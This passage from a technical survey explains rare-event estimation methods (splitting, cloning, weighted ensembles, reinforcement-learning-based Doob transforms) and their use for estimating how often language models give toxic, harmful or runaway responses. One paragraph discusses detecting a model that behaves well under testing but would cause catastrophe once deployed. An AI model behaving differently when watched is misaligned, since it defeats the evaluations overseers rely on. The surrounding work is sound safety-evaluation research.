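These failures were spread very unevenly. On a problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The cross-entropy method can exploit such patterns. Kim and colleagues used it to fit a separate distribution to each blank in a template, and mixed in some ordinary problems to limit the importance weights.

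The largest reduction in samples compared with plain sampling was 156-fold, for Gemini on one template. The next largest for any model and template was 17-fold, and many were below fivefold. The coloured-ball problem shows why some reductions were small. If 82% of failures share one value, favouring that value can reduce the number of samples by a factor of at most 1/0.18, or about 5.6, because the remaining failures are still as hard to find as before. The measured reduction was at most 5.4-fold. On the template with the 156-fold reduction, Gemini's failures were concentrated in particular combinations of values for two blanks, as when it had to multiply 35 by 43.

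The estimates also distinguished between models that were all more than 99.9% accurate. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen on 0.061%. Both rates are far above the 0.001% that five nines allows. The method would also be harder to start if failures were that rare, because it has no score for near misses. It therefore cannot raise its threshold in stages and has to find some failures by plain sampling first. Its largest rounds used 100,000 problems, which would contain one failure on average at a rate of 0.001%.

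Kim and colleagues measured the savings by resampling from the answers they had already collected, at least 16 for every version of every problem. The experiment therefore shows what the method would have saved, but doesn't show that it can make an impractical test practical.

Templates suit problems with obvious blanks to fill. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, constructed a more general distribution of prompts for their method, RARETRAP. It starts with a code z of 200 independent normal random numbers and turns it into 40 tokens with the help of a surrogate, a language model whose token embeddings are available. An embedding is the vector by which a model represents a token. For each position ℓ in the prompt, RARETRAP computes a point among the surrogate's embeddings:

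e_ℓ(z) = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z

Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the embeddings, Q places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space, and R_ℓ is a rotation specific to position ℓ. RARETRAP draws Q and the rotations at random at the start and then keeps them fixed. It picks the token nearest to each point, joins the 40 tokens into text and sends the text to the target system. It needs only the surrogate's embeddings, so the target can be a commercial model accessible only through an interface.

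Unlike tokens, the code z can be changed slightly, which may change a few tokens or none. RARETRAP can therefore use subset simulation, the form of splitting from structural engineering. It uses two scores. The first is the length of the response, with a failure at 20,000 tokens. The second is repetition, computed as 1 − D₂D₃D₄, where Dₙ is the fraction of sequences of n consecutive tokens that are distinct, with a failure at 0.99 or above.

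RARETRAP first tries 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them cause a failure, it reports the fraction that did and stops. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000 and starts splitting, keeping the top tenth at each level and making 900 new queries per additional level. The table gives some results for long responses with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, as the surrogate. The last column is the estimated probability multiplied by the number of queries.

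| Target model | Estimated probability | Queries | Hits expected from as many plain queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 200 | 200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.39 | 200 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 1,900 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 1,900 | 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 2,800 | 11 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.0013 | 2,800 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.00034 | 3,700 | 1.2 |

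The abstract's figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies only to common failures. Eshra and colleagues ran 40 tests on ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 16 of the tests stopped after 200 prompts, having used only plain sampling. With 1,900 queries, splitting beats plain sampling only for probabilities below about 5%, even with ideal copies. The benefit is clearer for the rarest failure among these models, repetition in Qwen3-14B, which has a probability of 0.00041. With 3,700 queries, ideal splitting would have a relative error of 17%, compared with 81% for plain sampling.

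Several differences complicate the comparison between the commercial and open-weight models. The open-weight models always chose the most likely next token, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sampled their responses, so their results depend on chance in the response as well as in the prompt. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's failures, the model used its entire token limit on hidden reasoning and produced no visible answer. A safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts to Claude before it could respond, so its failure rate among the prompts that passed was nearly four times its rate over all prompts.

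Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four cases, and in each one the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered. Their algorithm does not correct for ties, which they note may bias the estimates. Ties can arise because many prompts can produce responses of the same length, and different codes can produce the same prompt.

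The more basic limitation is that the probabilities refer to an artificial set of prompts, whose 40 tokens need not form a sentence, let alone a request that a user might make. The results also depend on the surrogate and on the method for turning codes into tokens. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of a very long response was 0.55 with the model as its own surrogate and 0.0093 with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. With Nemotron as its own surrogate, at least half of the responses reached the length limit, but the median response was 592 tokens when a simpler random projection turned the same codes into prompts.

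For this reason, Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment. Changing the surrogate changes the quantity being measured, so neither of Nemotron's two figures is the model's "true" failure rate. Researchers can still use the figures to compare models on the same prompts if they keep the surrogate fixed, although the ranking could differ for prompts from real users.

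Wu and Hilton suggest using an artificial distribution to look for a model that behaves well in testing but would cause a catastrophe after release. The distribution would have to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability. Any clearly positive estimate for the catastrophic behaviour would then be a warning, whatever its size, even though it would not predict the failure rate in deployment. The definition of a catastrophe would need to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident, and the estimator would have to work at probabilities far below those in any of these experiments.

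## Cloning and weighted ensembles

Splitting copies a particle when it reaches a level. Cloning and weighted ensembles instead copy and remove particles at set times, while all the trajectories are still running. These methods suit scores that build up gradually, such as the number of heads so far in a series of coin flips.

### The cloning algorithm

Giardinà, Kurchan and Peliti (2006), in *Direct evaluation of large-deviation functions*, introduced cloning for physical systems far from equilibrium. They adapted it from diffusion Monte Carlo, a method for solving the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics. Nemoto, Bouchet and colleagues (2016), in *Population dynamics method with a multi-canonical feedback control*, set out a common version, which starts with N particles and repeats four steps:

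1. Run the target system for one step (or a short stretch) from each particle's current state.
2. Give each particle the weight e^(s × gain), where the gain is the increase in its score during the step.
3. Record the mean weight. The population would grow by this factor if we let it.
4. Replace each particle with a number of copies that is, on average, its weight divided by the mean weight. Then add or remove a few particles at random to bring the total back to N.

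A trajectory's gains add up to its final score, so its weights multiply to e^(sφ). Copying trajectories in proportion to their weights therefore makes the final population an approximate sample from the tilted distribution Q_s. The product of the recorded growth factors estimates Z(s), which a single path-sampling chain cannot estimate.

If 1,000 particles each flip a fair coin and s = ln 9, about 500 get heads and have weight 9, and the other 500 get tails and have weight 1, so the mean weight is 5. Each particle with heads leaves 1.8 copies on average and each with tails leaves 0.2, so about 900 of the 1,000 new particles have heads. The same thing happens on every flip. If the population were not held at 1,000, it would grow fivefold per flip. The logarithm of this factor, ln 5 ≈ 1.61, is the scaled cumulant generating function λ(s) at s = ln 9.

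To recover p, we undo the tilt on the final population:

p ≈ (product of growth factors) × (average of e^(−sφ(x)) 1_A(x) over the final particles)

After 20 flips the product is about 5²⁰, so each final particle with at least 18 heads contributes about the same weight as a success with the 0.9 coin, and the others contribute nothing. The average is 0.0002, which is the correct value.

If we draw the copies independently in proportion to the weights, we need about 2,700 particles for a relative error of 10%. This is far fewer than the 497,000 sets needed with plain sampling, but more than the 190 needed with the 0.9 coin. The coin is still fair, so half of the flips are tails, which the algorithm mostly discards, and every round of copying adds some noise.

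Giardinà and colleagues reduced this waste in their main version by tilting each step before taking it. They multiply the probability of every possible next state by e^(s × gain), then divide by the sum of the results, K, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The number of copies then depends on K. For the coin, K is always 5, so every clone gets the same number of copies and the method reduces to flipping the 0.9 coin. In most systems K varies from state to state. In their first test, particles hopped around a ring of 100 sites and could move only if the next site was empty, so K depended on how many particles had room to move. With 1,000 clones, the growth rates agreed closely with an exact formula.

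Their second test was a particle bouncing around a deterministic billiard. They added tiny random kicks so that the copies would separate. *A framework for the direct evaluation of large deviations in non-Markovian processes* (2016) shows that cloning also works when the next step depends on the whole history, as it does in a language model.

Physicists have since used cloning on larger systems, and *Limit theorems for cloning algorithms* (2019) cites work on extreme heat waves in climate models. The sign of s is worth checking in this literature. For example, *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (Rose, Mair and Garrahan, 2020) weights trajectories by e^(−s × score), so negative s favours high scores.

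### Sequential Monte Carlo

Statisticians call the same procedure sequential Monte Carlo. Its best-known use is tracking something hidden, such as an aircraft's position, from a series of noisy measurements. Each particle is a guess at the aircraft's path, and its weight at each step is the probability of the latest measurement if the guess is right. Cloning is the case where the weight is e^(s × gain), and splitting at fixed times is the case where the weight is 1 for particles above a threshold and 0 for the rest.

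Copying between steps stops the weights from compounding. Suppose we flip the fair coins to the end without copying and average the final weights, 9 to the power of the number of heads. Each flip multiplies the ratio of the mean squared weight to the square of the mean weight by 1.64, so after 20 flips the estimate of Z has a relative variance of about 19,800/N. With copying after every flip, each flip instead adds about 0.64/N to the relative variance, for a total of about 12.8/N.

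The estimate of Z is right on average for any number of particles, provided that each particle's expected number of copies is exactly proportional to its weight. The argument given earlier for splitting with fixed levels also applies here. However, physicists usually want the logarithm of Z, and the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average. With ten particles, the average log growth per flip is 1.574 instead of 1.609. Over 20 flips, this shortfall roughly halves the typical estimate of Z.

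Every run has the same bias, so averaging the logarithms over repeated runs does not remove it. Averaging the estimates of Z removes the bias in principle, but for long trajectories a few very large values dominate the average. With ten particles and 200 flips, the relative variance of a single run is about 240,000. Using a larger population works better, but the bias falls slowly. For the coin, halving it takes twice as many particles. *Current Fluctuations and Statistics During a Large Deviation Event* (2008) used an exactly solvable model to trace discrepancies in cloning results to the limited number of copies.

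### Few surviving ancestors

As in splitting, copying leaves the final particles with few distinct ancestors. In the coin example, about 55 of the 1,000 original particles still have descendants after 20 flips, and about six do after 200.

Whether shared ancestry matters depends on the system. In the ring model of Giardinà and colleagues, the hopping particles formed a traffic jam, and all the clones in a run had it in nearly the same place because they shared an ancestor. This did not harm the estimates, because the score was the rate at which particles moved around the ring, which does not depend on where the jam is. In text, the opening can decide whether a later failure is likely, and a population with six openings may represent that dependence badly.

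Nemoto and colleagues explain when the problem becomes severe by comparing the distribution of all particles alive at a given moment with the distribution of those whose descendants survive to the end. The two differ because the algorithm copies particles based on their past behaviour. At any moment, many particles that did well earlier are already drifting back to normal, and their lines will die out. The later population descends from the few that are still well placed.

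The share of current particles in state x is p_now(x), and the share of the final population descended from them is p_past(x). A particle in state x therefore has p_past(x)/p_now(x) descendants at the end, on average. If this ratio is a million at the states that matter, the method needs at least about a million particles, since one particle cannot have more descendants than the whole population. With fewer, the estimate is biased, and averaging repeated runs of the same size does not remove the bias.

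The ratio grows exponentially as the noise driving a system gets weaker. Nemoto and colleagues tested this on a single particle in a valley-shaped landscape, with a score that rewarded time spent far up one side. Below a certain noise strength, ordinary cloning approached the right answer very slowly as they added clones.

### Adding a control force

Their remedy is to push the system towards the rare behaviour and correct the weights for the push. If Q is the altered distribution of the next step, each particle's weight becomes

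weight = e^(s × gain) × P(step)/Q(step)

The push should be just strong enough that all particles have equally good prospects. To find it, the method runs ordinary cloning once and compares the two distributions. Where ancestors were more common than current particles, the system needs a push towards those states. The push comes from an artificial landscape V, and each run gives a better estimate of it:

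V_new(x) = V(x) + ln[p_now(x)/p_past(x)]

The force points downhill in V, towards the states with many surviving descendants. The method repeats the run with the new force, measures both distributions again, and updates V. With the ideal force, the two distributions are the same, every particle has the same weight, and no particles need to be copied.

For the coin, the ideal push is to a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. A head then has weight 9 × 0.5/0.9 = 5, and a tail has weight 1 × 0.5/0.1 = 5. An imperfect push to a probability of 0.8 gives weights of 5.6 and 2.5, which still reduces the relative variance per flip from 0.64 to 0.06.

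Nemoto and colleagues described V by a polynomial with four adjustable coefficients, which could not match the ideal landscape exactly. After two rounds of feedback at moderate noise, the variance in the expected number of descendants still fell from 0.33 to 0.0064. At weak noise, the controlled method kept giving the correct growth rate where ordinary cloning had failed.

Their example had only one coordinate, and they acknowledge that the ideal force is hard to represent in systems with many, though they expect rough approximations to help there too. With a large enough population, copying corrects for errors in the force, which is an advantage over using the force alone.

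### The weighted ensemble

Huber and Kim introduced the weighted ensemble in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. Like cloning, it pauses all the particles at set times. But it does not need a tilt, and its particles carry probability weights that always add up to 1. At each pause, it works as follows:

1. Sort the particles into bins, each meant to contain particles with similar prospects.
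2. Give every occupied bin the same number of places in the next population.
3. Fill a bin's places by drawing from its particles in proportion to their weights.
4. Divide the bin's total weight equally among the new particles.

A bin with a few unusual particles ends up with many copies of them, each with a small weight, while a crowded bin of ordinary particles ends up with fewer particles than it started with, each with a large weight. The estimate of p is the total weight of the particles in the rare set at the end.

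For the coin, suppose we start with 1,000 particles, pause once after ten flips, and sort them into bins for ten heads, nine heads, eight heads, and seven or fewer. The bins start with about 1, 10, 44 and 945 particles, and the method brings each bin to 250. If one particle had ten heads, it becomes 250 particles with a weight of 0.000004 each, and about 14 of them will reach 18 heads.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. To see why, multiply each particle's weight by its committor and add up the results. At the start this sum is p. Running the system leaves its expected value unchanged, because a committor is the average of the committors one step later. Refilling the bins also leaves it unchanged. If a particle has weight w in a bin with total weight W and n places, each place goes to it with probability w/W and carries weight W/n, so its copies have an expected total weight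 of

n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w

At the end, the committor is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the sum is the estimate. We never need to know the committors. The bins can depend on the particles found so far without introducing bias, unlike adaptive levels in static splitting.

### What makes a good bin

The choice of bins does affect the variance. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, derived its value for large populations. If there are N particles, N times the variance approaches

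U₀ + Σ (π_b²/α_b) H_b

where the sum runs over all bins at all pauses. U₀ is the variance due to the stretch before the first pause. For bin b, π_b is its probability under the target system and α_b its share of the particles. H_b measures how much the committor at the next pause varies among trajectories from the bin, with a value of 1 or 0 if the run is over by then.

In the coin example, dividing by p² gives 100 for the first ten flips and 291 for the bins, a total of 391 compared with 4,970 for plain sampling. One well-informed pause therefore makes the method about 13 times as efficient as plain sampling. No choice of bins can remove the 100 from the first ten flips, because the bins can only copy openings that ordinary sampling has already produced.

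Giving each bin the same number of particles is simple but not ideal. Liu and colleagues show that the best share for a bin is proportional to π_b√H_b, so bins that are both probable and uncertain get more particles. With those shares, the coin's total falls to 267. The bin with seven or fewer heads has no chance of success, so it gets no particles, whereas equal allocation wastes a quarter of the population on it.

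Poorly chosen bins can increase the variance. Suppose we split one bin at random into two parts, with 90% and 10% of its probability. Equal allocation gives half of the particles to the smaller part, and that resampling step then contributes 64% more variance than it would have without the split. Adding bins therefore helps only if they separate trajectories with different prospects.

### A test on toxic stories

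Liu and colleagues appear to be the first to apply the weighted ensemble to language models. Their main test used TinyStories-33M, a larger relative of the children's story model that Dorman and colleagues studied. The model continued a prompt by 20 tokens, and the rare event was a continuation that a trained classifier labeled strongly toxic. They ran 14,336 particles and paused them every four tokens.

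At the early pauses, Liu and colleagues sorted the particles by the model's hidden states, which are vectors of its activations, because the toxicity classifier's score for a few harmless words is a poor guide to whether the next dozen will be toxic. They reduced each vector to 32 numbers and grouped similar ones into 12 clusters, which served as bins. From the eighth token on, they binned the particles by the classifier's score for the text so far, with finer divisions at the toxic end.

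This needs no extra training, but it requires access to the model's internals. Binning by the classifier's score alone requires only the ability to pause and resume a completion.

The table shows results for a prompt about a girl who finds a huge cabinet in her living room. The event's probability, estimated from 1,048,576 direct samples, is 0.0000124. The row for direct sampling is calculated for the same budget as the other methods, 14,336 completions. "Gain" is the variance of direct sampling at that budget divided by the variance of the method.

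| Bins | Zero estimates | Typical error of one run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct sampling) | 84% | 237% | 1 |
| Layer 4, average over tokens, then classifier | 3% | 161% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 joined with the final layer, latest token, then classifier | 6% | 167% | 2.02 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then classifier | 9% | 236% | 1.01 |
| Classifier throughout | 6% | 386% | 0.38 |
| Random | 91% | 565% | 0.18 |

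The best bins halved the number of completions needed for a given accuracy. At this probability, a relative error of 10% would take about 3.7 million completions instead of 8.1 million. The classifier's score alone did worse than direct sampling, even though it rarely gave a zero estimate. When their training samples are counted in the budget, the two comparison methods, twisted sequential Monte Carlo and activation steering, also did worse than direct sampling by the same calculation, with gains of about 0.5 and 0.6.

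These gains are uncertain because each is calculated from the spread of about 40 runs, which depends mostly on a few large estimates. The difference between 2.16 and 1.01 could be partly due to chance. The reference value is also rough, with a relative error of about 28%, because it is based on only 13 toxic continuations. Liu and colleagues report that the averages of their best methods fall within 1% to 4% of this value, but agreement that close is partly luck.

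A run can also produce many failures and still estimate their probability poorly. With the best bins, 77% of the final particles were toxic, and they had an effective sample size of about 750. Had they been independent, the error would have been about 4%, but it was 161%. The likely reason is that many of them shared an ancestor. When a run happens to find a dangerous opening early, cloning turns it into thousands of toxic endings, and the estimate depends mainly on how much weight that opening had.

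### Why the gains are small

The coin gained a factor of 13 from one pause because its bins separated trajectories exactly by committor. A gain of two from several pauses suggests that the hidden-state clusters contain only a little information about which texts will turn toxic. Alternatively, toxicity may arrive within a word or two, without any early sign. In that case, better bins would not help much, and a method would have to change which tokens the model produces. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

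Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on StrongREJECT, a set of requests for harmful help. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, they used 1,024 completions per run and estimated reference values from 10,000 direct samples. The weighted ensemble with hidden-state bins came closer to the references than any other method in the comparison. Its average estimates of the probability of a harmful answer were 2.2% for a disinformation prompt (reference 2.6%), 3.2% for a hate and harassment prompt (reference 3.8%) and 0.31% for a prompt about illegal goods (reference 0.25%).

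That comparison omitted direct sampling with the same budget, which would produce about 27, 39 and 3 harmful answers per run. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the gains over direct sampling are about 0.9, 0.6 and 5. With only five runs per prompt, none of these figures is reliable. The results show that the method runs on a model of this size, but the events were too common to test whether it can find rare ones.

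### Reusing samples for a new event

A weighted ensemble takes all its text from the unaltered model, so whatever its gain, the final weights are valid for any event, including one that nobody had in mind during the run. If a company later widens its definition of harmful text, it can judge the stored completions again and add up the weights of those that now count as harmful. Methods that steer the model towards one kind of failure seldom produce other kinds, and a perfectly targeted proposal would never produce them.

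Liu and colleagues tested this on stories about a rhinoceros by lowering the toxicity threshold after the runs were complete. The event's reference probability rose from 0.000044 to 0.00029. The reused ensembles gave averages that differed from the new value by about 1% to 14%, while the two steering methods gave estimates about 60% too low.

Lowering a threshold is a mild change, because the runs had already concentrated on texts that were nearly toxic enough. Reusing the runs to estimate the probability of an unrelated event, such as a leaked password, would still give the right answer on average. But because the texts were binned by toxicity, the estimate could easily be noisier than one from the same number of direct samples.

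## Learning the bias with reinforcement learning and neural networks

A weighted ensemble can copy a promising partial trajectory only after the unaltered system has produced one. The alternative is to change the system's steps so that promising trajectories become common, as Nemoto and colleagues did with their simple control force. Reinforcement learning, which trains a decision rule (a policy) by trial and error to maximize reward, can fit rules far more flexible than that force, including neural networks.

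### The Doob transform

The best possible change to each step is the step-by-step form of the ideal proposal, which mathematicians call the Doob transform, after Joseph Doob. With h for the committor, it is

Q(step) = P(step) × h(after)/h(before)

Multiplying these factors along a trajectory cancels every committor except the first, which is p, and the last, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. That leaves P(x)/p for a success and 0 for a failure, which is the ideal proposal.

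For at least 18 heads in 20 flips, the probabilities depend on the count so far:

| Flips so far | Chance that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|
| None | 0.905 |
| 10 heads | 0.82 |
| 9 heads, 1 tail | 0.91 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 1 |
| 19 heads | 0.5 |

After ten heads in a row, the sequence can still succeed with two tails in the ten remaining flips, so the push towards heads weakens. After 19 heads, success is certain and the last flip is fair.

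The tilted distribution has a similar formula. In place of the committor, it uses g, the average of e^(s × future gain) over ordinary continuations of the partial trajectory:

Q_s(step) = P(step) × e^(s × gain) × g(after)/g(before)

g is 1 at the end of a trajectory and Z(s) at the start. In between, g(before) is the average of e^(s × gain) × g(after) over ordinary steps, so we can calculate g backwards from the end. When the score is the number of heads and s = ln 9, each remaining flip multiplies g by 5, so the chance of heads becomes ½ × 9/5 = 0.9 on every flip.

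Tilting each step separately, which Touchette warns against, leaves out the ratio of the two g's. Working backwards requires a value of g for every state the system could reach. This is feasible for coins but not for proteins or text, so there we have to approximate the transform.

### A variational form

To learn an approximation, we need a quantity that increases as a policy Q gets closer to the tilted distribution. Write D(Q‖P) for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over trajectories drawn from Q. Substituting the formula for Q_s gives

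D(Q‖Q_s) = D(Q‖P) − s E_Q[φ(x)] + ln Z(s)

which rearranges to

s E_Q[φ(x)] − D(Q‖P) = ln Z(s) − D(Q‖Q_s)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The left side therefore has a maximum of ln Z(s), which only the tilted distribution reaches. We can estimate the left side from the policy's own trajectories without knowing Z(s).

For the coin at s = ln 9, the left side is 1.10 per flip for a fair coin, 1.57 for a coin with an 80% chance of heads, and 1.61 for a coin with a 90% chance. The last value is ln 5, the exact maximum. A coin that always lands heads gets the highest score, but its left side is only 1.50 because it departs too far from the fair coin.

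Rose and colleagues showed that this maximisation is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward for each step is

reward = s × gain − ln(Q(step)/P(step))

The return is the total reward over a trajectory. The second term here keeps the policy's choices random by penalizing departures from the original system. Standard reinforcement learning has no such term, so it tends to produce a policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation.

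The return is also the logarithm of an importance weight. The rewards add up to

R(x) = sφ(x) + ln(P(x)/Q(x))

so e^R is the contribution of one trajectory to an importance-sampling estimate of Z(s). Under the Doob transform, every trajectory has the same return, ln Z(s), and one sample gives the exact answer.

The value function V is the current policy's average return from a given partial trajectory onwards. For the best policy, V equals ln g, so learning the value function amounts to learning the Doob transform. *Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling* (2026) derives the same relation for systems that jump between states in continuous time.

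Developers often train language models with this objective too. They maximise a reward, such as a prediction of how much people will like an answer, minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. Dividing this difference by β gives the formula above with s = 1/β, so a perfectly trained model would sample from the original distribution tilted by e^(reward/β). A chatbot is still useful if it always gives one kind of good answer, but an estimate of the failure probability has to include every kind of failure.

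### The actor-critic algorithm

The simplest way to train the policy is to run it, then make each step more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed. This update is right on average but noisy, because the credit for one step depends on the random outcomes of all later steps. Subtracting the value function from the return removes some of the noise.

Rose and colleagues' actor-critic algorithm removes more by replacing most of the return with an estimate. It trains a policy (the actor) and an approximate value function (the critic) together. After each step, it calculates

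δ = reward + V(after) − V(before)

This is called the temporal-difference error, and it measures how much better the step turned out than the critic predicted. If δ is positive, the algorithm makes the step more likely and raises V(before). If δ is negative, it does the opposite.

For the coin at s = ln 9, suppose the policy starts as a fair coin and the critic is accurate. Then δ is 1.10 for a head and −1.10 for a tail, so the algorithm makes heads more likely. When the chance of heads reaches 90%, the reward is 2.20 − 0.59 = 1.61 for a head and 0 + 1.61 = 1.61 for a tail. The rewards are equal, so δ is zero for both and learning stops.

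An inaccurate critic biases the updates, and the critic is untrained at the start. Rose and colleagues therefore suggest having it learn faster than the policy.

Their first test was a random walk of 100 steps, each up or down by one with equal probability. The target was a walk that never goes below zero and ends at zero. Here the Doob transform has an exact formula. At height x with r steps left, the chance of going up is

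½ × (x + 2)/(x + 1) × (r − x)/r

At height zero this equals 1, and it falls to zero when the walk has just enough steps left to get home.

A forbidden walk has a weight of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so Rose and colleagues gave these walks small positive weights instead. Each step below zero multiplied the weight by e^(−5), and ending at height x multiplied it by e^(−7x²). With a separate parameter for every height and time, the actor-critic algorithm achieved the highest return, success rate and variety of walks of the three algorithms they compared. The two that used full returns sometimes received huge early penalties, which pushed some probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that they hardly changed afterwards.

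Small neural networks gave worse results than the table of parameters. The networks produced too little variety, and training became unstable if it went on too long. Rose and colleagues attribute the instability to the networks' tendency to forget earlier experience when successive training examples are similar. Common remedies are to train on a random selection of stored steps and to use a slowly updated copy of the critic for the predictions.

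An ordinary walk meets the original condition about once in 640 attempts, so this event is not very rare. The test shows whether the algorithm learns the right distribution, not how well it finds rare events.

The second test was a particle hopping around a ring of 1,000 sites, with a score that counted its net steps in one direction. The walk has no end, so Rose and colleagues maximised the average reward per step, whose highest possible value is the growth rate λ(s). They started training at each tilt with the policy learned at the previous one. The actor-critic estimates of λ(s) agreed closely with exact values. The common shortcut of giving less weight to later rewards was less accurate near tilts where the particle's behaviour changes, because events far apart in time are strongly correlated there.

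### Learning a force

Das, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning of rare diffusive dynamics*, extended the algorithm to particles that move continuously under a force F and random noise. For such systems, the Doob transform changes only the force and leaves the noise alone. The policy is therefore a new force F_θ, and its KL divergence from the original system is

D(Q‖P) = ½ E_Q[∫ |G⁻¹(F_θ − F)|² dt]

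where G sets the strength of the noise. The cost grows with the square of the added push, and pushing is cheaper in directions where the noise is strong.

In one test, a particle had to cross from one valley to another within a fixed time, by either of two mirror-image routes. Das and colleagues compared the actor-critic algorithm with one that used full returns minus the value function. The full-return algorithm settled on one route. The actor-critic algorithm spent more time exploring the first valley, found both routes, and after further training used them almost equally. At the end of the first stage of training, the two algorithms' estimates of the normaliser were similar, so the estimates alone would not have revealed the missing route.

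The two forces differed in a similar way on a landscape with a shallow valley between two barriers. Under the actor-critic force, particles crossed the first barrier, stayed in the middle valley for most of the available time, and then crossed the second. Under the full-return force, they passed through the middle valley quickly, which is a less likely way to cross both barriers.

Das and colleagues also studied a particle driven around a ring. When the particle had no inertia, the largest error in λ(s) was about 1%, and training was up to 100 times faster than with an earlier method that had no value function. When it had inertia, the actor-critic algorithm was still accurate after about 100 million time steps per tilt, but the earlier method failed to converge at some tilts with the same amount of data.

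All these systems have at most two coordinates. In the two-route test, the force was a sum of bell-shaped functions on a grid of 21 × 21 positions and 41 times, which requires 18,081 coefficients for each of the force's two components. Each additional coordinate would multiply that number by about 21. Das and colleagues expect systems of many particles to need neural networks, which bring instability.

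### Finding the first successes

Learning from successes is circular, because the policy needs successes before it can learn to produce them. If the reward depends only on getting at least 18 heads, a batch of 60 sets of fair flips has about a 1.2% chance of containing any success, and the policy learns nothing about how to succeed from a batch without one.

Das and colleagues faced this problem in the two-valley example. They first trained the force to reduce the squared distance between the particle's final position and the target, which every run can do to some extent. Once the particles were crossing, they switched to the real condition. For the coin, the head count could play the same role as the distance. This approach requires a graded score, which can push the policy in the wrong direction, just as it can with splitting. In the two-valley example, the full-return algorithm had already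 settled on its single route during the first stage of training.

The objective only weakly penalizes that choice. Suppose a policy perfectly reproduces one route, which accounts for a fraction f of the event's probability, and never produces the others. Its objective is only ln(1/f) below the maximum. The shortfall is 0.69 when the policy misses half of the event's probability and 4.6 when it misses 99%. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, the maximum is −20.7, and a user who sees training level off at −21.4 can't tell that half of the probability is missing.

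This is because D(Q‖Q_s) averages over the policy's own trajectories, so routes the policy never takes don't appear in the average. The cross-entropy method uses the opposite divergence, which averages over trajectories in the event and is infinite if the policy cannot produce some of them. For the event of at least 18 heads or at least 18 tails, the cross-entropy method leaves a single coin fair, while the objective here would push it towards heads or tails.

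A policy that conditions on the previous flips can cover both sides of a two-sided event. The Doob transform for this event makes the first flip fair. If it lands heads, the next flip is heads with probability 0.82, and the policy keeps favouring whichever side is ahead. Training can still end at a one-sided policy, even when the model could represent a better one.

### Correcting an imperfect policy

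An imperfect policy can still give correct probabilities, because we know how likely it was to take each step. The simplest correction is importance sampling. Suppose training stops at a coin with an 80% chance of heads. Its average return over 20 flips is 31.3 instead of 32.2, so using the return as an estimate of ln Z(s) makes the estimate of Z(s) 2.4 times too low. Averaging e^R instead gives an unbiased estimate of Z(s). To estimate the chance of at least 18 heads to within 10%, the 0.8 coin needs about 510 sets of 20 flips, compared with 190 for the 0.9 coin.

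Rose et al. and Das et al. suggest combining the learned policy with path sampling or cloning when long trajectories make the weights too uneven. In path sampling, the policy can be the separate model R that generates the new endings.

In cloning, Nemoto and colleagues weighted each controlled step by e^reward. Using the critic to weight each particle by e^δ instead can improve on this. The algorithm then makes extra copies of a particle if its prospects have turned out better than the critic predicted. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate values cancel, and the weights multiply to e^R divided by e^V(start). Multiplying the product of the mean weights by e^V(start) therefore estimates Z(s) without bias, however poor the critic is. Language-model researchers call e^V a twist function.

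None of these corrections is likely to recover a route that the policy almost never takes.

### Learned forces and generated paths in molecules

Chemists have trained neural networks to push much larger systems. Seong and colleagues introduced TPS-DPS in 2025. Its network takes the positions of a molecule's atoms and outputs a force towards the target shape. Under an ideal force, the logarithm of the importance weight would be the same for every successful trajectory, so training reduces the variance of that logarithm. Training this way can reuse stored trajectories from earlier versions of the network, and it is less prone to settling on one route than minimising the KL divergence.

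The network may also never recover if nearly all the first stored trajectories are failures of the same kind, because it keeps training on them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Control Policies for Robust Molecular Transition Path Sampling*, found that the success of TPS-DPS varied greatly with the random numbers that initialise the network. They tried two remedies. FS-TPS draws the force from a distribution that the network learns, with a bonus for keeping that distribution broad. LaS-TPS draws a short list of random numbers and decodes it into a force on the whole molecule, so the atoms receive coordinated pushes.

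The table shows the average percentage of paths that reached the target shape, with the standard deviation between training runs.

| Molecule | TPS-DPS | FS-TPS | LaS-TPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide (22 atoms) | 46 ± 28 | 70 ± 9 | 73 ± 5 |
| Chignolin (166 atoms) | 27 ± 17 | 31 ± 8 | 39 ± 11 |
| BBL (711 atoms) | 29 ± 13 | 35 ± 13 | 36 ± 14 |

The TPS-DPS figure for BBL leaves out two of seven runs, which broke down early in training. On the smallest molecule, removing the bonus for a broad distribution reduced the success rate of FS-TPS to 30%. Adding fixed noise to the TPS-DPS force did not produce as large a gain as the bonus.

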